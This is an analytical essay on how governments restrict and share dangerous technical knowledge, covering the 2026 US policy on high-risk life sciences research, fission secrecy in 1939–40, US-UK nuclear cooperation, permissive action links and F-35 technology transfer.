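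Suppose a laboratory breeds drug-resistant tuberculosis bacteria to find out which mutations doctors should test for. Making an agent resistant to treatment is the third outcome on the list. A cautious university would classify the experiment as potentially dangerous and perhaps advise against it, since a mistake could cost it five years of funding. Another could declare the work safe because tuberculosis spreads slowly and the strain would never leave a secure room, and it would probably escape an audit. Both would have followed the text in good faith. The projects that NIH paused in 2025 suggest that officials lean towards caution, since they included antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen, according to Huxiu.

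Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the policy was intended to have a chilling effect on infectious disease research in general. The American Society for Microbiology also objected. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training, "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research to detect, prevent, and treat illness". The society represents the scientists whose grants are at stake, but it has a point that a ban would also harm public health. The policy partly accounts for this in a footnote instructing reviewers to weigh the benefit of new medical countermeasures against the possible harm.

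The government imposed the ban mainly because it considers some experiments so dangerous that no likely benefit could justify them. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the ban the first explicit prohibition of its kind. Officials also wanted to restore public trust and to replace several complicated and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard", in the words of *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by the health department's preparedness office (ASPR).

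The claim that the new rules are clear is hard to accept, since the earlier ones at least named the pathogens they covered. Dropping the list does have an advantage, since a virus no longer falls outside the rules just because it is unlisted, as H7N9 did under the EU's rules. The agencies could still make the rules clear in their guidance, for example by working through typical experiments on influenza, tuberculosis and crop diseases.

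### Computer models and journals

The policy focuses more on what scientists make in the laboratory than on what they write down. Federal money may fund a purely computational project to design a new and dangerous pathogen, as long as no entity of concern takes part. The restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the pathogen. A White House office will convene a group to monitor developments combining biology and artificial intelligence, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) noted that the administration chose not to prohibit funding for biological research that uses AI.

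Exempting computational projects is odd in a policy that counts an "information hazard" among the possible harms, because these projects produce only information. The case for the exemption is that much of modern biology is done on computers, most of it harmless, and that a design cannot infect anyone until a laboratory makes it, which usually requires buying synthetic DNA or a machine that produces it. From July 2027, a separate rule will require researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. The same requirement will apply to the machines from October 2027. Researchers without federal funding can buy elsewhere, and the design may already be public by then.

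The policy only advises journals on publication. Journals "should consider" procedures for reviewing papers on potentially dangerous gain-of-function research, and editors "could consider" stricter scrutiny than ordinary peer review. If a journal asks authors to identify such work, they must describe their precautions and the status of their university's review. The preparedness office says the policy is not meant to impede publishing.

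Many journals had some form of screening long before this. In 2003 the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and other leading journals agreed to ask for changes to a paper, or refuse it, if the potential harm of publishing it outweighed the benefit. Typically, a journal asks authors or referees to flag concerns, and the editors then consult biosecurity specialists. Journals seem to rarely refuse papers on these grounds, though outsiders would seldom hear about it when they do.

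A milder remedy is to delay publishing a sensitive detail. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published a report by Californian scientists on what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, but left out the genetic sequence because no antitoxin was known to work against it. Federal scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did, and the sequence is now public. Withholding the sequence was easier than redacting the H5N1 papers would have been, because doctors could use the main finding without it and the reason for secrecy would end once an antitoxin was shown to work.

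Journals also receive papers late, and many biologists post a preprint before an editor reads the manuscript. The preprint server bioRxiv screens submissions for dual-use research, but authors it rejects can post the paper on another website.

The grant may therefore restrict publication more than the journal does. A project's risk-reduction plan can include limits on transferring technology or sharing information, and a duty to alert publishers before submitting a manuscript. Once the agency approves the plan, it becomes a condition of the grant, and a breach can bring the five-year penalty. This could create a new difficulty for international teams, because export controls still apply under the policy. A scientist who agrees to withhold a method to satisfy a funder may then need a licence to send it to a partner abroad.

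## Nuclear weapons knowledge shared with an ally and with a rival

In 1939, physicists studying uranium had no advisory board, grant condition or export licence to stop them from publishing a dangerous result. Some tried to arrange secrecy themselves. After governments took over, the United States shared much of its knowledge of nuclear weapons with Britain, broke off the exchange, and resumed it twelve years later. It also gave its main rival, the Soviet Union, some help in keeping weapons under control.

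### The attempt to withhold fission results

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons can split uranium nuclei, a process called fission. If each split released more than one new neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently moved to New York, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935, he suggested that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews.

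Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi considered a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would happen and take precautions.

On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was also investigating whether fission releases neutrons. He said that he might send a cable in a few weeks, and that perhaps scientists should take steps to keep the subject out of print. This was more tentative than Szilard's recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, which describe the letter as a clear proposal not to publish if fission released neutrons. Two days after Szilard's letter, Fermi also wrote to Joliot about fission but did not mention secrecy. Joliot received no cable,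 and in March his team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi and Szilard had meanwhile found the same thing, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still objected to secrecy but agreed to respect the majority's wishes, so he asked the *Physical Review* to delay the Columbia papers. Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Szilard's, then cabled Paris with a more detailed plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, and the journals would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists and a group in Washington supported the plan, and Niels Bohr did too, despite his doubts.

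Joliot refused because he believed in open science and did not expect every laboratory to keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. If a competitor published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. The French also thought that a bomb was many years away and that copies of the papers would reach Germany anyway. An American news service had wrongly reported that the Washington group had already made the French discovery, so little seemed left to hide.

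In April the French published an estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true average is about 2.5. German physicists wrote to their government about the possibilities, a British physicist warned his, and both countries began official research. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous. That seems fair about Germany, but the French paper also helped start the British research that showed, a year later, that a uranium bomb was practical.

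### What changed in 1940

Scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission once war broke out in September 1939. American journals kept publishing on it, and the US government left the matter to the physicists. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors. George Pegram, a senior physicist at Columbia, asked Fermi to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for reactors. German scientists later made an error in measuring carbon's absorption that Fermi's result might have corrected, and they relied instead on heavy water, which they never had enough of.

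The gaps in this informal system became obvious on 15 June 1940, when the *Physical Review* published a paper from Berkeley that pointed the way to plutonium. The two physicists who wrote it had not noticed the connection with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested.

Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had already begun to organise a review committee under the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences. He asked journal editors to send him every paper on fission. The committee read the papers by post, released the harmless ones and circulated the rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the authors he expected to publish their work eventually, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Within a few weeks the committee was reviewing all American research on fission, although no law required anyone to take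 part.

The war does more than the plan's design to explain why Breit succeeded, because Joliot had rejected a very similar plan. Germany was defeating France that June, and Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Breit also had the backing of a national academy, and he needed only American editors to cooperate because British and French scientists were already withholding their results. An American who held back a paper therefore ran less risk that a foreign competitor would publish first.

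Withholding fission research from publication kept the results secret but also hinted that a weapons programme existed. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing in journals. He concluded that the United States was working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

### What Britain could learn under the Quebec Agreement

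Britain was ahead at first. In 1941 a British committee reported that a bomb was feasible, which helped persuade the United States to build one. By early 1943 the American programme was much larger, and its leaders had begun to restrict what they told the British. In February, according to the U.S. State Department's *List of papers*, Churchill asked for the exchange of information to resume. He and Roosevelt settled the terms in Quebec on 19 August.

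Under the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, use it against anyone else without the other's consent, or pass information to third parties except by mutual consent. What a British scientist could learn depended on the job:

- Members of a joint policy committee and their immediate technical advisers exchanged everything.
- Researchers exchanged information fully, but only with people working on the same part of the project.
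- For the design and operation of large plants, the committee approved arrangements case by case, and only if they would help finish the bomb sooner.

British scientists therefore worked on the bomb itself at Los Alamos but learned much less about the plants that made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State. The limit also had a commercial purpose, because American officials suspected that Britain wanted the plant designs for its postwar industry. Churchill had to let the US president decide what commercial benefit Britain would receive.

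The rule on third parties soon caused trouble with France. Hans Halban, a member of Joliot's team, had fled to Britain in 1940, and the British had made an agreement with him that involved sharing information with the French. The Americans objected when they found out. Churchill urged his government to give way, and Britain broke its obligations to France, according to Fandom's *Quebec Agreement*, a volunteer-written wiki article. The British could have avoided this conflict by declaring their existing promises before signing.

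### The 1946 Act and Britain's own bomb

In September 1944, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park, New York, to continue full collaboration after Japan's defeat. In November 1945, President Truman, new British Prime Minister Clement Attlee, and Canada's Mackenzie King signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" without having agreed on what the phrase meant.

Attlee argued that Britain had given up building its own plants during the war to help the joint effort, and was now entitled to what it needed to build them. Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science and that he had never intended to provide designs for a plutonium reactor. Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, adds that the Americans were also concerned that Britain would be very exposed in a future war, and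 that a new agreement, which the United Nations Charter might require the governments to make public, could upset talks on international control of atomic energy.

The US Congress ended most of the remaining exchange with the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator McMahon. The Act created a legal category, Restricted Data, for information on making atomic weapons and the materials they need. Such information is restricted from the moment someone produces it, even if no official has classified it. Few members of Congress knew what Roosevelt had promised in the Quebec Agreement, which stayed secret until Britain published it in 1954. When Churchill showed the agreement to McMahon after the Act passed, McMahon said that there would have been no such Act if the senators had seen it.

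Britain still had uranium to bargain with. From July 1946, Britain and the United States divided new ore equally, and Britain accumulated more than it needed while the American programme ran short. Under a new arrangement reached in January 1948, the United States received most of the ore, and Britain received information in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed. The arrangement also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to be asked before the Americans used the bomb. Arneson acknowledges that the United States shared less in the nine areas than Britain wanted.

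Talks on a closer partnership collapsed in early 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had worked at Los Alamos for the British, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Britain tested its first atomic bomb on 3 October 1952, off the coast of Western Australia.

### The 1958 test of "substantial progress"

Congress relaxed the law slightly in 1954. A military agreement the following year allowed the two countries to exchange information for defence planning and training. Hansard (1956) records Sir Walter Monckton, the British defence minister, telling Parliament that American law still barred exchanges on the design and manufacture of weapons. The Soviet launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 changed attitudes in Washington. Within weeks, President Eisenhower promised Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, that he would ask Congress to amend the Act.

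The United States amended its Atomic Energy Act on 2 July 1958 to allow more sharing of nuclear weapons information with allies, and signed the Mutual Defence Agreement with Britain the next day. The U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data* sets out the conditions that still apply to sharing weapon designs. The other country must have made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons", need the information to improve its ability to design, develop or make such weapons, and contribute substantially to the common defence. The president must also determine that sharing will promote American security and will not create an unreasonable risk.

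The congressional committee behind the amendment explained that a partner had to be able to make several kinds of weapon by itself. Theoretical knowledge or a few tests would not be enough, and in practice only Britain qualified.

A partner that already has the bomb gains less from a design than one that has none, so the test limits how much sharing can help new countries build weapons. A partner that passes also has its own secrets to lose and discoveries to offer in return. But the test rewards the independent programme that the United States had tried to discourage, since an ally that relied on American protection learned nothing about design.

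France, which first tested a bomb in 1960, never had such an agreement. From the 1970s, American officials helped it indirectly through what they called negative guidance. French scientists described what they planned to do, and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. This narrowed the search without anyone handing over a design, although scientists can learn a good deal from a series of yes-or-no answers.

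### What the twelve-year break cost and protected

The first meetings under the new agreement show how far Britain had got without American help. The two sides described their weapons to each other in Washington in August 1958. In Albuquerque the next month, the Americans handed over blueprints and specifications for several warheads and received similar information in return. According to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Quarterly Progress Report to the Joint Committee* (1958), the Americans quickly realised that Britain had reached an advanced stage in both atomic and hydrogen weapons. In the areas they compared, they judged British knowledge to be roughly at the American level of 1954 to 1956. They did not want to adopt any complete British weapon, but expected some British advances to be useful.

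*Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, is more sceptical, attributing the close partnership partly to a bluff about British progress on the hydrogen bomb and partly to the work of one physicist, John Ward. Britain may well have exaggerated its early hydrogen bomb tests in 1957, but it had carried out successful tests before the Washington meeting, and bluff can hardly explain what American specialists concluded after hearing the details. The article is more persuasive about what followed, when Britain manufactured American designs as its own and the United States gained considerable power over British nuclear policy.

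The main harm from the break was duplicated work. Britain built plants and ran tests to learn things the Americans already knew, though nobody can say exactly how much work a continued exchange would have saved. The Americans went without British ideas during the same period. Safety may have suffered too. At the first meetings, the Americans noticed that the British had apparently made no major effort to ensure that an accident to a weapon's conventional explosives could not set off a nuclear explosion. In October 1957 a fire at the Windscale plutonium reactors in north-west England spread radioactive material over the surrounding countryside. The British had designed and run those reactors with little access to American operating experience, but it is uncertain whether more access would have prevented the fire.

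It is less clear what the break protected. Fuchs had given the Soviet Union the essentials of the plutonium bomb in 1945, so the 1946 Act came too late to keep them secret, and the Soviets tested a bomb three years before Britain did. The break may have protected later American work on the hydrogen bomb. Sharing that work with Britain would have been risky, since Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had handled atomic matters in Washington, was also a Soviet agent. He fled to Moscow in 1951.

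The Act did not prevent Britain from acquiring the bomb. Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build one, partly because it could no longer count on American help. The evidence suggests that the break in cooperation delayed Britain by several years but did little to delay the Soviet Union, the main target of the secrecy.

### Working groups and the extension of 2024

British and American specialists exchange most of their information through joint working groups, known as JOWOGs. Each group covers a technical subject, such as weapon materials, conventional explosives or computer modelling. Members visit each other's laboratories, compare results and write reports. Senior officials review the groups' work at regular "stocktake" meetings.

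The UK Government's *Amendment to the Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom* (2024) contains the current rules on who decides what to share. For defence plans, training, intelligence on other countries' weapons and military reactors, the two governments decide jointly what is necessary. For weapon design, the country that owns the information decides after consulting the other, so neither can demand a design from the other.

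Some other rules follow the information after it has crossed the Atlantic:

- The recipient may pass it to a third country only if the originator authorises this or has already shared it with that country.
- Both governments must review any publication that draws on shared information before it appears.
- If the recipient makes an invention from shared information, it normally hands over its patent rights in the originator's country but keeps a free licence for government and defence use.

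These rules are much stricter than those of ITER, whose members promised to publish their results. They also cover what a scientist derives from shared information, so a British researcher who learns something from an American report may need American clearance years later to publish work that builds on it.

Since 1958 the exchange of information has had no fixed end date, but the part of the Agreement covering transfers of nuclear material and equipment needed periodic renewal and was due to expire at the end of 2024. The two governments signed an amendment on 25 July 2024 that removed the date. Biden (2024), in *Letter to Congressional Leaders Transmitting an Amendment to the 1958 Agreement*, told Congress that all provisions would now be indefinite and made the finding on unreasonable risk that the law requires. The amendment also allows technology for naval reactors to flow from Britain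 to the United States as well as the other way, according to U.S. Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024). (Australia needed a separate agreement for the submarines it is to acquire under AUKUS, its partnership with the two countries.)

RUSI's *US and UK plan indefinite extension of nuclear weapons co-operation pact* (2024) reports that Malcolm Chalmers, a British defence analyst, welcomed the change because a future American government could no longer use a renewal as leverage. Critics noted that renewals had also given legislators a chance to object. In Beyond Nuclear International's *Poodles and puppet masters* (2024), David Cullen of the Nuclear Information Service, a British research group, argued that the aim was to put the arrangement "beyond democratic accountability in perpetuity". The House of Lords debated the amendment but had no power to block it.

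Chalmers is right about renewals, but the United States has other leverage. It can still decide that Britain does not need a particular design, and Congress could change the law again. *The Shifting Dynamics of UK-US Nuclear Weapons Cooperation* (2024), which draws on British archives, finds that cooperation has fluctuated since 1958 even with the Agreement in force.

### Permissive action links

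The United States shared weapon designs with Britain to improve British weapons. Its narrower aim in sharing knowledge with the Soviet Union was to make an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion less likely.

A permissive action link is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. Because higher commanders control the code, a soldier, pilot or thief who has the weapon cannot use it alone. American laboratories developed the first of these locks around 1960. In 1960, members of Congress visited bases in Europe and saw American bombs on allied aircraft guarded only by a young sentry. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered the locks for American weapons stationed in Europe.

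A Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could have destroyed an American city, so the United States had good reason to want Soviet weapons locked too. In December 1962, John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, publicly described the idea at an arms control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) explains that the early locks were simple enough for the Americans to share basic designs without compromising sensitive weapons information.

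It is unclear how much difference this made. The Soviet Union later had blocking devices of its own, but its leaders already had strong reasons to keep control of their officers. Helping also carried a military risk, because a government that trusts its locks may send weapons to more units or keep them closer to the front. American officials had to weigh that risk against the danger of a Soviet weapon without a lock.

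### Ding's argument about simple and complex help

The United States has not always offered rivals this kind of help. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), argues that much depends on the technology. If a safety device is simple, one side can explain the principle in a speech or paper, and the other side's engineers can build their own version. Neither side has to reveal how its weapons work, and they do not need to trust each other much.

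Complex devices require more than written instructions. Engineers learn much of what they need, known as tacit knowledge, by working alongside people who have already solved the problem. For example, designers built later permissive action links deep into the warhead so that nobody could bypass them. An engineer would therefore have to know a good deal about a foreign weapon to fit one to it. The country offering help might expose its own designs, and the recipient would have to show a rival where its weapons were vulnerable. According to Ding, governments will accept such close contact only if their experts already trust each other.

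Ding supports this with American decisions about several nuclear powers. In the 1990s, the United States declined to share permissive action links with China. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes the two countries' cooperation on nuclear science, power, and civil safety and security after the political opening of the early 1970s, with China a latecomer "eager to learn". But their weapons laboratories began working together on security only in the mid-1990s, mostly on protecting and accounting for nuclear material. That work stopped in 1999, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

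The United States also gave Pakistan limited help. After the attacks of September 2001, it feared that extremists might seize a Pakistani weapon. It paid for training, fences, detectors and other equipment to guard the arsenal, but did not provide its own permissive action links. American officials worried about the legal limits on helping Pakistan's weapons programme, and the Pakistanis suspected that the devices might contain a hidden switch that would disable their weapons. Equipment outside the warhead raised both concerns less, which fits Ding's argument.

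These cases differed in more than technical complexity. Accusations of spying would have made it hard for any American president to help China with its warheads, however simple the device. American law also restricted what officials could share, and Pakistan, unlike China, is not among the five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states. With only a handful of cases, nobody can separate these influences reliably. Ding's argument is still useful because it explains why the same government could publicise an early lock during the Cold War but withhold a later one from a country it had better relations with.

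### The Joint Verification Experiment

If experts must trust each other to help with complex problems, rivals need a way to build that trust. In 1988, American and Soviet weapons scientists worked together at each other's test sites on a task that required each side to reveal very little.

The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had not ratified it, and suspected the Soviets of breaking the limit because of readings from distant earthquake detectors. But the hard rock beneath the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries shock waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so a Soviet test could look larger than it was. Soviet officials preferred to rely on distant detectors, while the Americans wanted to measure explosions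 on site.

The American method measured an explosion's yield, the total energy it released, using a cable in a nearby hole. As the shock wave spread through the rock, it crushed the cable, and instruments at the surface sent electrical pulses down the cable to track how quickly it shortened. A more powerful explosion crushes the cable faster, so scientists could calculate the yield from this rate.

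On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American nuclear test in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet test near Semipalatinsk. Each side had its own equipment near the other's weapon and could have used it to spy, since a cable close to a bomb might pick up electrical signals that reveal something about its design. The scientists therefore agreed on devices that would block those signals but let through the later ones needed to measure the yield.

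The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to verify the treaty. They signed detailed rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as a case where rivals' cooperation on verification helped arms control. The cooperation worked partly because both sides wanted the same number and could agree precisely on what else to hide. Limiting what is shared would be harder when helping with a warhead's safety, since the engineers may not know in advance which details matter.

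The scientists stayed in contact after the measurements ended. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet scientists in Nevada, became Russia's minister of atomic energy in 1992 and supported cooperation between the weapons laboratories. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American scientists helped their Russian colleagues secure nuclear material and transport warheads safely. In 1994 Congress allowed the president to share Restricted Data to control weapons and nuclear material or to verify a treaty. The substantial progress test does not apply in these cases, but the president must find that the sharing serves the security of both countries. In December that year, the United States and Russia signed an agreement to exchange technical information on the safety and security of warheads.

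This fits Ding's view that close technical help follows earlier contact between experts, although the Soviet collapse was at least as important. Russia urgently needed money, and the United States feared that unpaid guards would sell nuclear material. Neither condition existed when the two sides measured each other's tests.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly concludes from permissive action links that past contact between specialists can make later cooperation possible. It also warns that helping China make its AI safer could advance China's AI capabilities, and suggests that discussing risk management and incident reporting may be safer than technical cooperation.

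Contact of this kind is hard to maintain. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security training centre outside Beijing in 2016, but their rivalry has since derailed official work on the subject, according to NTI (2026), an American nuclear security non-profit. Chinese and American experts still met there in July 2026, in a dialogue that began in 2018.

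## The F-35 and AUKUS: sharing defence technology by list and by partner

The 1958 Mutual Defence Agreement let the United States share nuclear weapons knowledge with one ally. Conventional weapons usually involve more partners, and private companies hold much of the technology. For the F-35 fighter, American officials mostly decided case by case what each partner could have. Since 2024, under its AUKUS security partnership with Australia and Britain, the United States has let approved users in the three countries exchange most defence technology without a licence, except for items on a published list.

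### What the F-35 partners paid for

The F-35 is a stealth aircraft, which means it is hard for radar to detect. In October 2001, the American company Lockheed Martin won the contract to develop it, and eight countries besides the United States helped pay. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a report by the US Congress's audit office, describes three levels of partnership based on how much a country contributed.

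| Level | Contributions to development, in millions of dollars | What the payment bought |
|---|---|---|
| I | Britain 2,056 | Ten posts in the programme office, a part in setting requirements and choosing the main contractor, no surcharge for development costs |
| II | Italy 1,028; Netherlands 800 | No surcharge for development costs |
| III | Turkey 175; Australia 144; Norway 122; Denmark 110; Canada 100 | One post each, no direct vote on requirements, possible relief from the surcharge |

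All partners would also receive their aircraft before countries that had not helped pay for development, and the partners did not have to share later cost increases. The estimated cost of development rose from about 33 billion dollars in GAO's 2003 report to 41.5 billion in its 2006 report. The United States covered the increase, so the partners' share fell from about 14 to 11 per cent.

The payments did not guarantee contracts for a country's companies, which had to compete for them, or buy access to American secrets. Partners' staff in the programme office could see most of the unclassified documents in its database, whatever their country had paid, but some files were for Americans only. Paying more helped mainly because it put more of a country's people on the technical teams, whose members could see documents that others had to request.

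Even the aircraft could differ, because the United States promised its partners a version only as similar to its own as its disclosure policy allowed. FlightGlobal's *Meanwhile, Lockheed Martin and USA face disclosure issue* reports that the programme office asked Lockheed to study how to flight-test the secret design changes this policy required.

A partner could also lose its place. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme and withheld the aircraft it had ordered, because Turkey had bought a Russian air defence system. American officials feared that the system's radar would collect data on how to detect an F-35.

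### How a disclosure decision worked

Suppose Lockheed asked to have a Dutch company make a door for the F-35, and the drawings revealed classified information about stealth. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter* (2006) explains how the US government would have handled the request.

1. **Disclosure.** Officials first decided whether the Netherlands could have the information at all. The Air Force could approve some releases itself. For anything beyond its authority, it had to ask the National Disclosure Policy Committee, which includes the State Department, the armed services and, as special members, agencies such as the CIA. A separate committee reviewed stealth technology.
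2. **Export licence.** Lockheed then applied to the State Department, which licenses arms exports under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The application named the information and the recipient, and the Pentagon's technology security office advised on it.
3. **Supplier's agreement.** Lockheed and the Dutch company also needed an agreement, approved by the State Department, on what technical help Lockheed would give. The Dutch company could not pass the drawings to a German subcontractor unless the approval covered that too.

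The disclosure committee could grant an exception only if the release met five conditions. The release had to be consistent with American foreign policy and with military and security objectives, benefit the United States, and include only what its purpose required. The recipient also had to protect the information to the same standard as the United States. Members tried to agree within 10 days. If one voted against the release, they had up to 20 days to negotiate before the chairman could decide. A member who still disagreed could appeal to the defence secretary or his deputy. By January 2006 the committee had granted six exceptions for the F-35.

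Licensing could take longer than disclosure. The Pentagon's inspector general reported that the State Department's review took more than 50 days in some cases. Officials tried to speed it up by advising companies on drafts. This could itself take six months, but it usually shortened the formal review. They also separated out simple applications, such as those for widely available items, and usually handled them in two to five days.

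Companies needed some information before they could bid. The programme office therefore used an exemption that let American companies send unclassified drawings and specifications to possible suppliers without a licence. The exemption did not cover design methods, engineering analysis or detailed manufacturing know-how. A Dutch bidder, for example, could learn the exact shape of a door but not why the designers had chosen that shape. By early 2006 the office had certified 350 requests to use the exemption.

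### Delays and an umbrella licence

The programme needed more than 400 export authorisations and amendments while Lockheed and a competitor were still testing designs, and officials expected the next phase to require over 1,000. In 2003 Lockheed could forecast its licensing work only three months ahead. One partner told GAO that some of its companies had missed the chance to bid because a licence would have taken too long, and that some American companies avoided foreign suppliers because of the paperwork. Lockheed said these problems had not excluded any foreign supplier from its own competitions. The two accounts could both be true, since other American companies also chose suppliers.

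To reduce the delays, the State Department approved an umbrella licence, the Global Project Authorization, in October 2002. Companies on an approved list could sign agreements to exchange certain unclassified data, and the department aimed to clear each agreement in five days. The licence excluded sensitive subjects such as stealth, radar and propulsion. According to GAO, 46 American companies could use it by 2006, but only three had. Many preferred ordinary licences because the umbrella licence required them to set up electronic records and data security systems, which were especially expensive for small companies.

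Although the licence had few users, contractors reported more than 400,000 exports under it between March 2003 and November 2004, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Controls Over the Export of Joint Strike Fighter Technology* (2006). A single agreement could cover any number of files and conversations. The auditors concluded that weaknesses in how the programme used the licence represented a loss of control over critical technology and a potential violation of ITAR.

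The government blacked out much of the evidence in the public version, so outsiders cannot judge how many exports broke the rules or whether any did harm. The replies show more clearly that nobody in the Pentagon wanted the job of checking. The programme office said the State Department was responsible for export controls and contractors already had to audit themselves every quarter. The auditors answered that Pentagon rules also required programme managers to protect their technology. They wanted suspected unauthorised exports reported to the State Department, but the programme office offered to refer them to the contractor, which would have left the company to handle its own possible violation.

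GAO had warned in 2003 that pressure to keep the programme on schedule could lead to careless reviews. Some Pentagon officials admitted that the programme's goals had already influenced decisions on what to release. The material was unclassified, but someone who collects enough of it can learn how to copy or counter a system. Even when a licence names the right recipient, the data may not be safe once they arrive. In 2016 a hacker stole about 30 gigabytes of data, some of it on the F-35, from a small Australian subcontractor with weak passwords.

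### Britain's demand for the source code

The longest argument was over the F-35's source code, the form of its software that programmers can read and change. About 8 million lines of it control the aircraft's flight, radar and weapons. Without the code, Britain might have to ask the Americans to repair a fault or fit a British missile, perhaps during a war the United States had stayed out of.

The United States had reasons to refuse. Anyone who obtained the code could learn how the aircraft finds targets and avoids detection, and a leak from one partner would endanger every F-35, including American ones. *US Guards JSF Crown Jewels* (2009), a Military.com article, adds that Americans worried about citizens of other European countries working for British companies.

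In 2005 the House of Commons Defence Committee questioned whether Britain should stay in the F-35 programme without firm assurances on technology, according to *US Export Controls and Technology Transfer Requirements*, a British academic paper (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2010). On 14 March 2006 Lord Drayson, the minister for defence procurement, told Congress that he would not be able to sign the production agreement unless Britain could "integrate, upgrade, operate and sustain the aircraft" without recourse to others. The head of Australia's defence staff in Washington made a similar demand. In FlightGlobal's *Australia and UK deliver technology transfer ultimatum*, Tom Burbage, Lockheed's manager for the programme, called the issue more emotional than factual but admitted that licensing was cumbersome.

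President Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, announced a settlement on 26 May. The White House's *Joint Statement by President Bush and Prime Minister Blair* (2006) promised that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft so that it "retains operational sovereignty". Both governments also promised to protect sensitive technology and said they were still working out the details. The statement did not mention source code.

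The two governments took the rest of the year to settle the details. They agreed on technology transfer in August, but the Commons committee still wanted the British government to prepare a "plan B" in case it had no adequate assurance by the end of December. Britain signed the production agreement on 12 December, according to Air Force Print News' *DOD, U.K. sign next stage JSF agreement* (2006).

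Three years later, in November 2009, the Pentagon ruled out sharing the code with any other country. "That includes everybody," Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs, told Reuters. He argued that the United States had given its partners other ways to upgrade their aircraft. It also planned a facility, probably at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, to develop new software and send it to every country flying the F-35. The Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF) Program* (2009) reproduces his remarks and the reply from Britain's Ministry of Defence, which said that it had the data it needed at that stage and was confident that it would later receive what it needed for operational sovereignty.

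The two leaders had probably never settled the dispute, although Moore and colleagues thought they had and saw this as the United States reopening it. Bush had promised that Britain would be able to upgrade its aircraft, and the Americans believed they could keep that promise without handing over the code.

By 2009 Britain was also in a weaker position to object. It had committed 2 billion dollars to development, planned two aircraft carriers around the F-35, and wanted the US Senate to approve a treaty on defence trade. A partner that needs particular knowledge should probably get the promise of it in precise terms before paying.

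### Mission data without the code

The partners' main workaround was to separate the aircraft's software from the data it uses. Before a flight, crews load mission data files, which help the aircraft recognise the radars and other equipment it may meet. If another country deploys a new radar, a British team can add the radar's signals to the file so that British aircraft can identify it. The team does not need to see the code that compares incoming signals with the file.

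Australia and Britain equally share the cost of a laboratory at Eglin that produces F-35 mission data files. It began producing them in temporary rooms in June 2018 and opened its own building in February 2020, according to AIN's *UK/Australia F-35 Software Lab Opens* (2020). In April 2024 the two air forces turned it into a joint unit, No. 80 Squadron, which also prepares data for Canada, according to King's *RAF, RAAF reactivate squadron for F-35 reprogramming mission* (2024). Janes, a defence publisher, reports that the laboratory lets the three countries reprogram mission data quickly for "sovereign missions".

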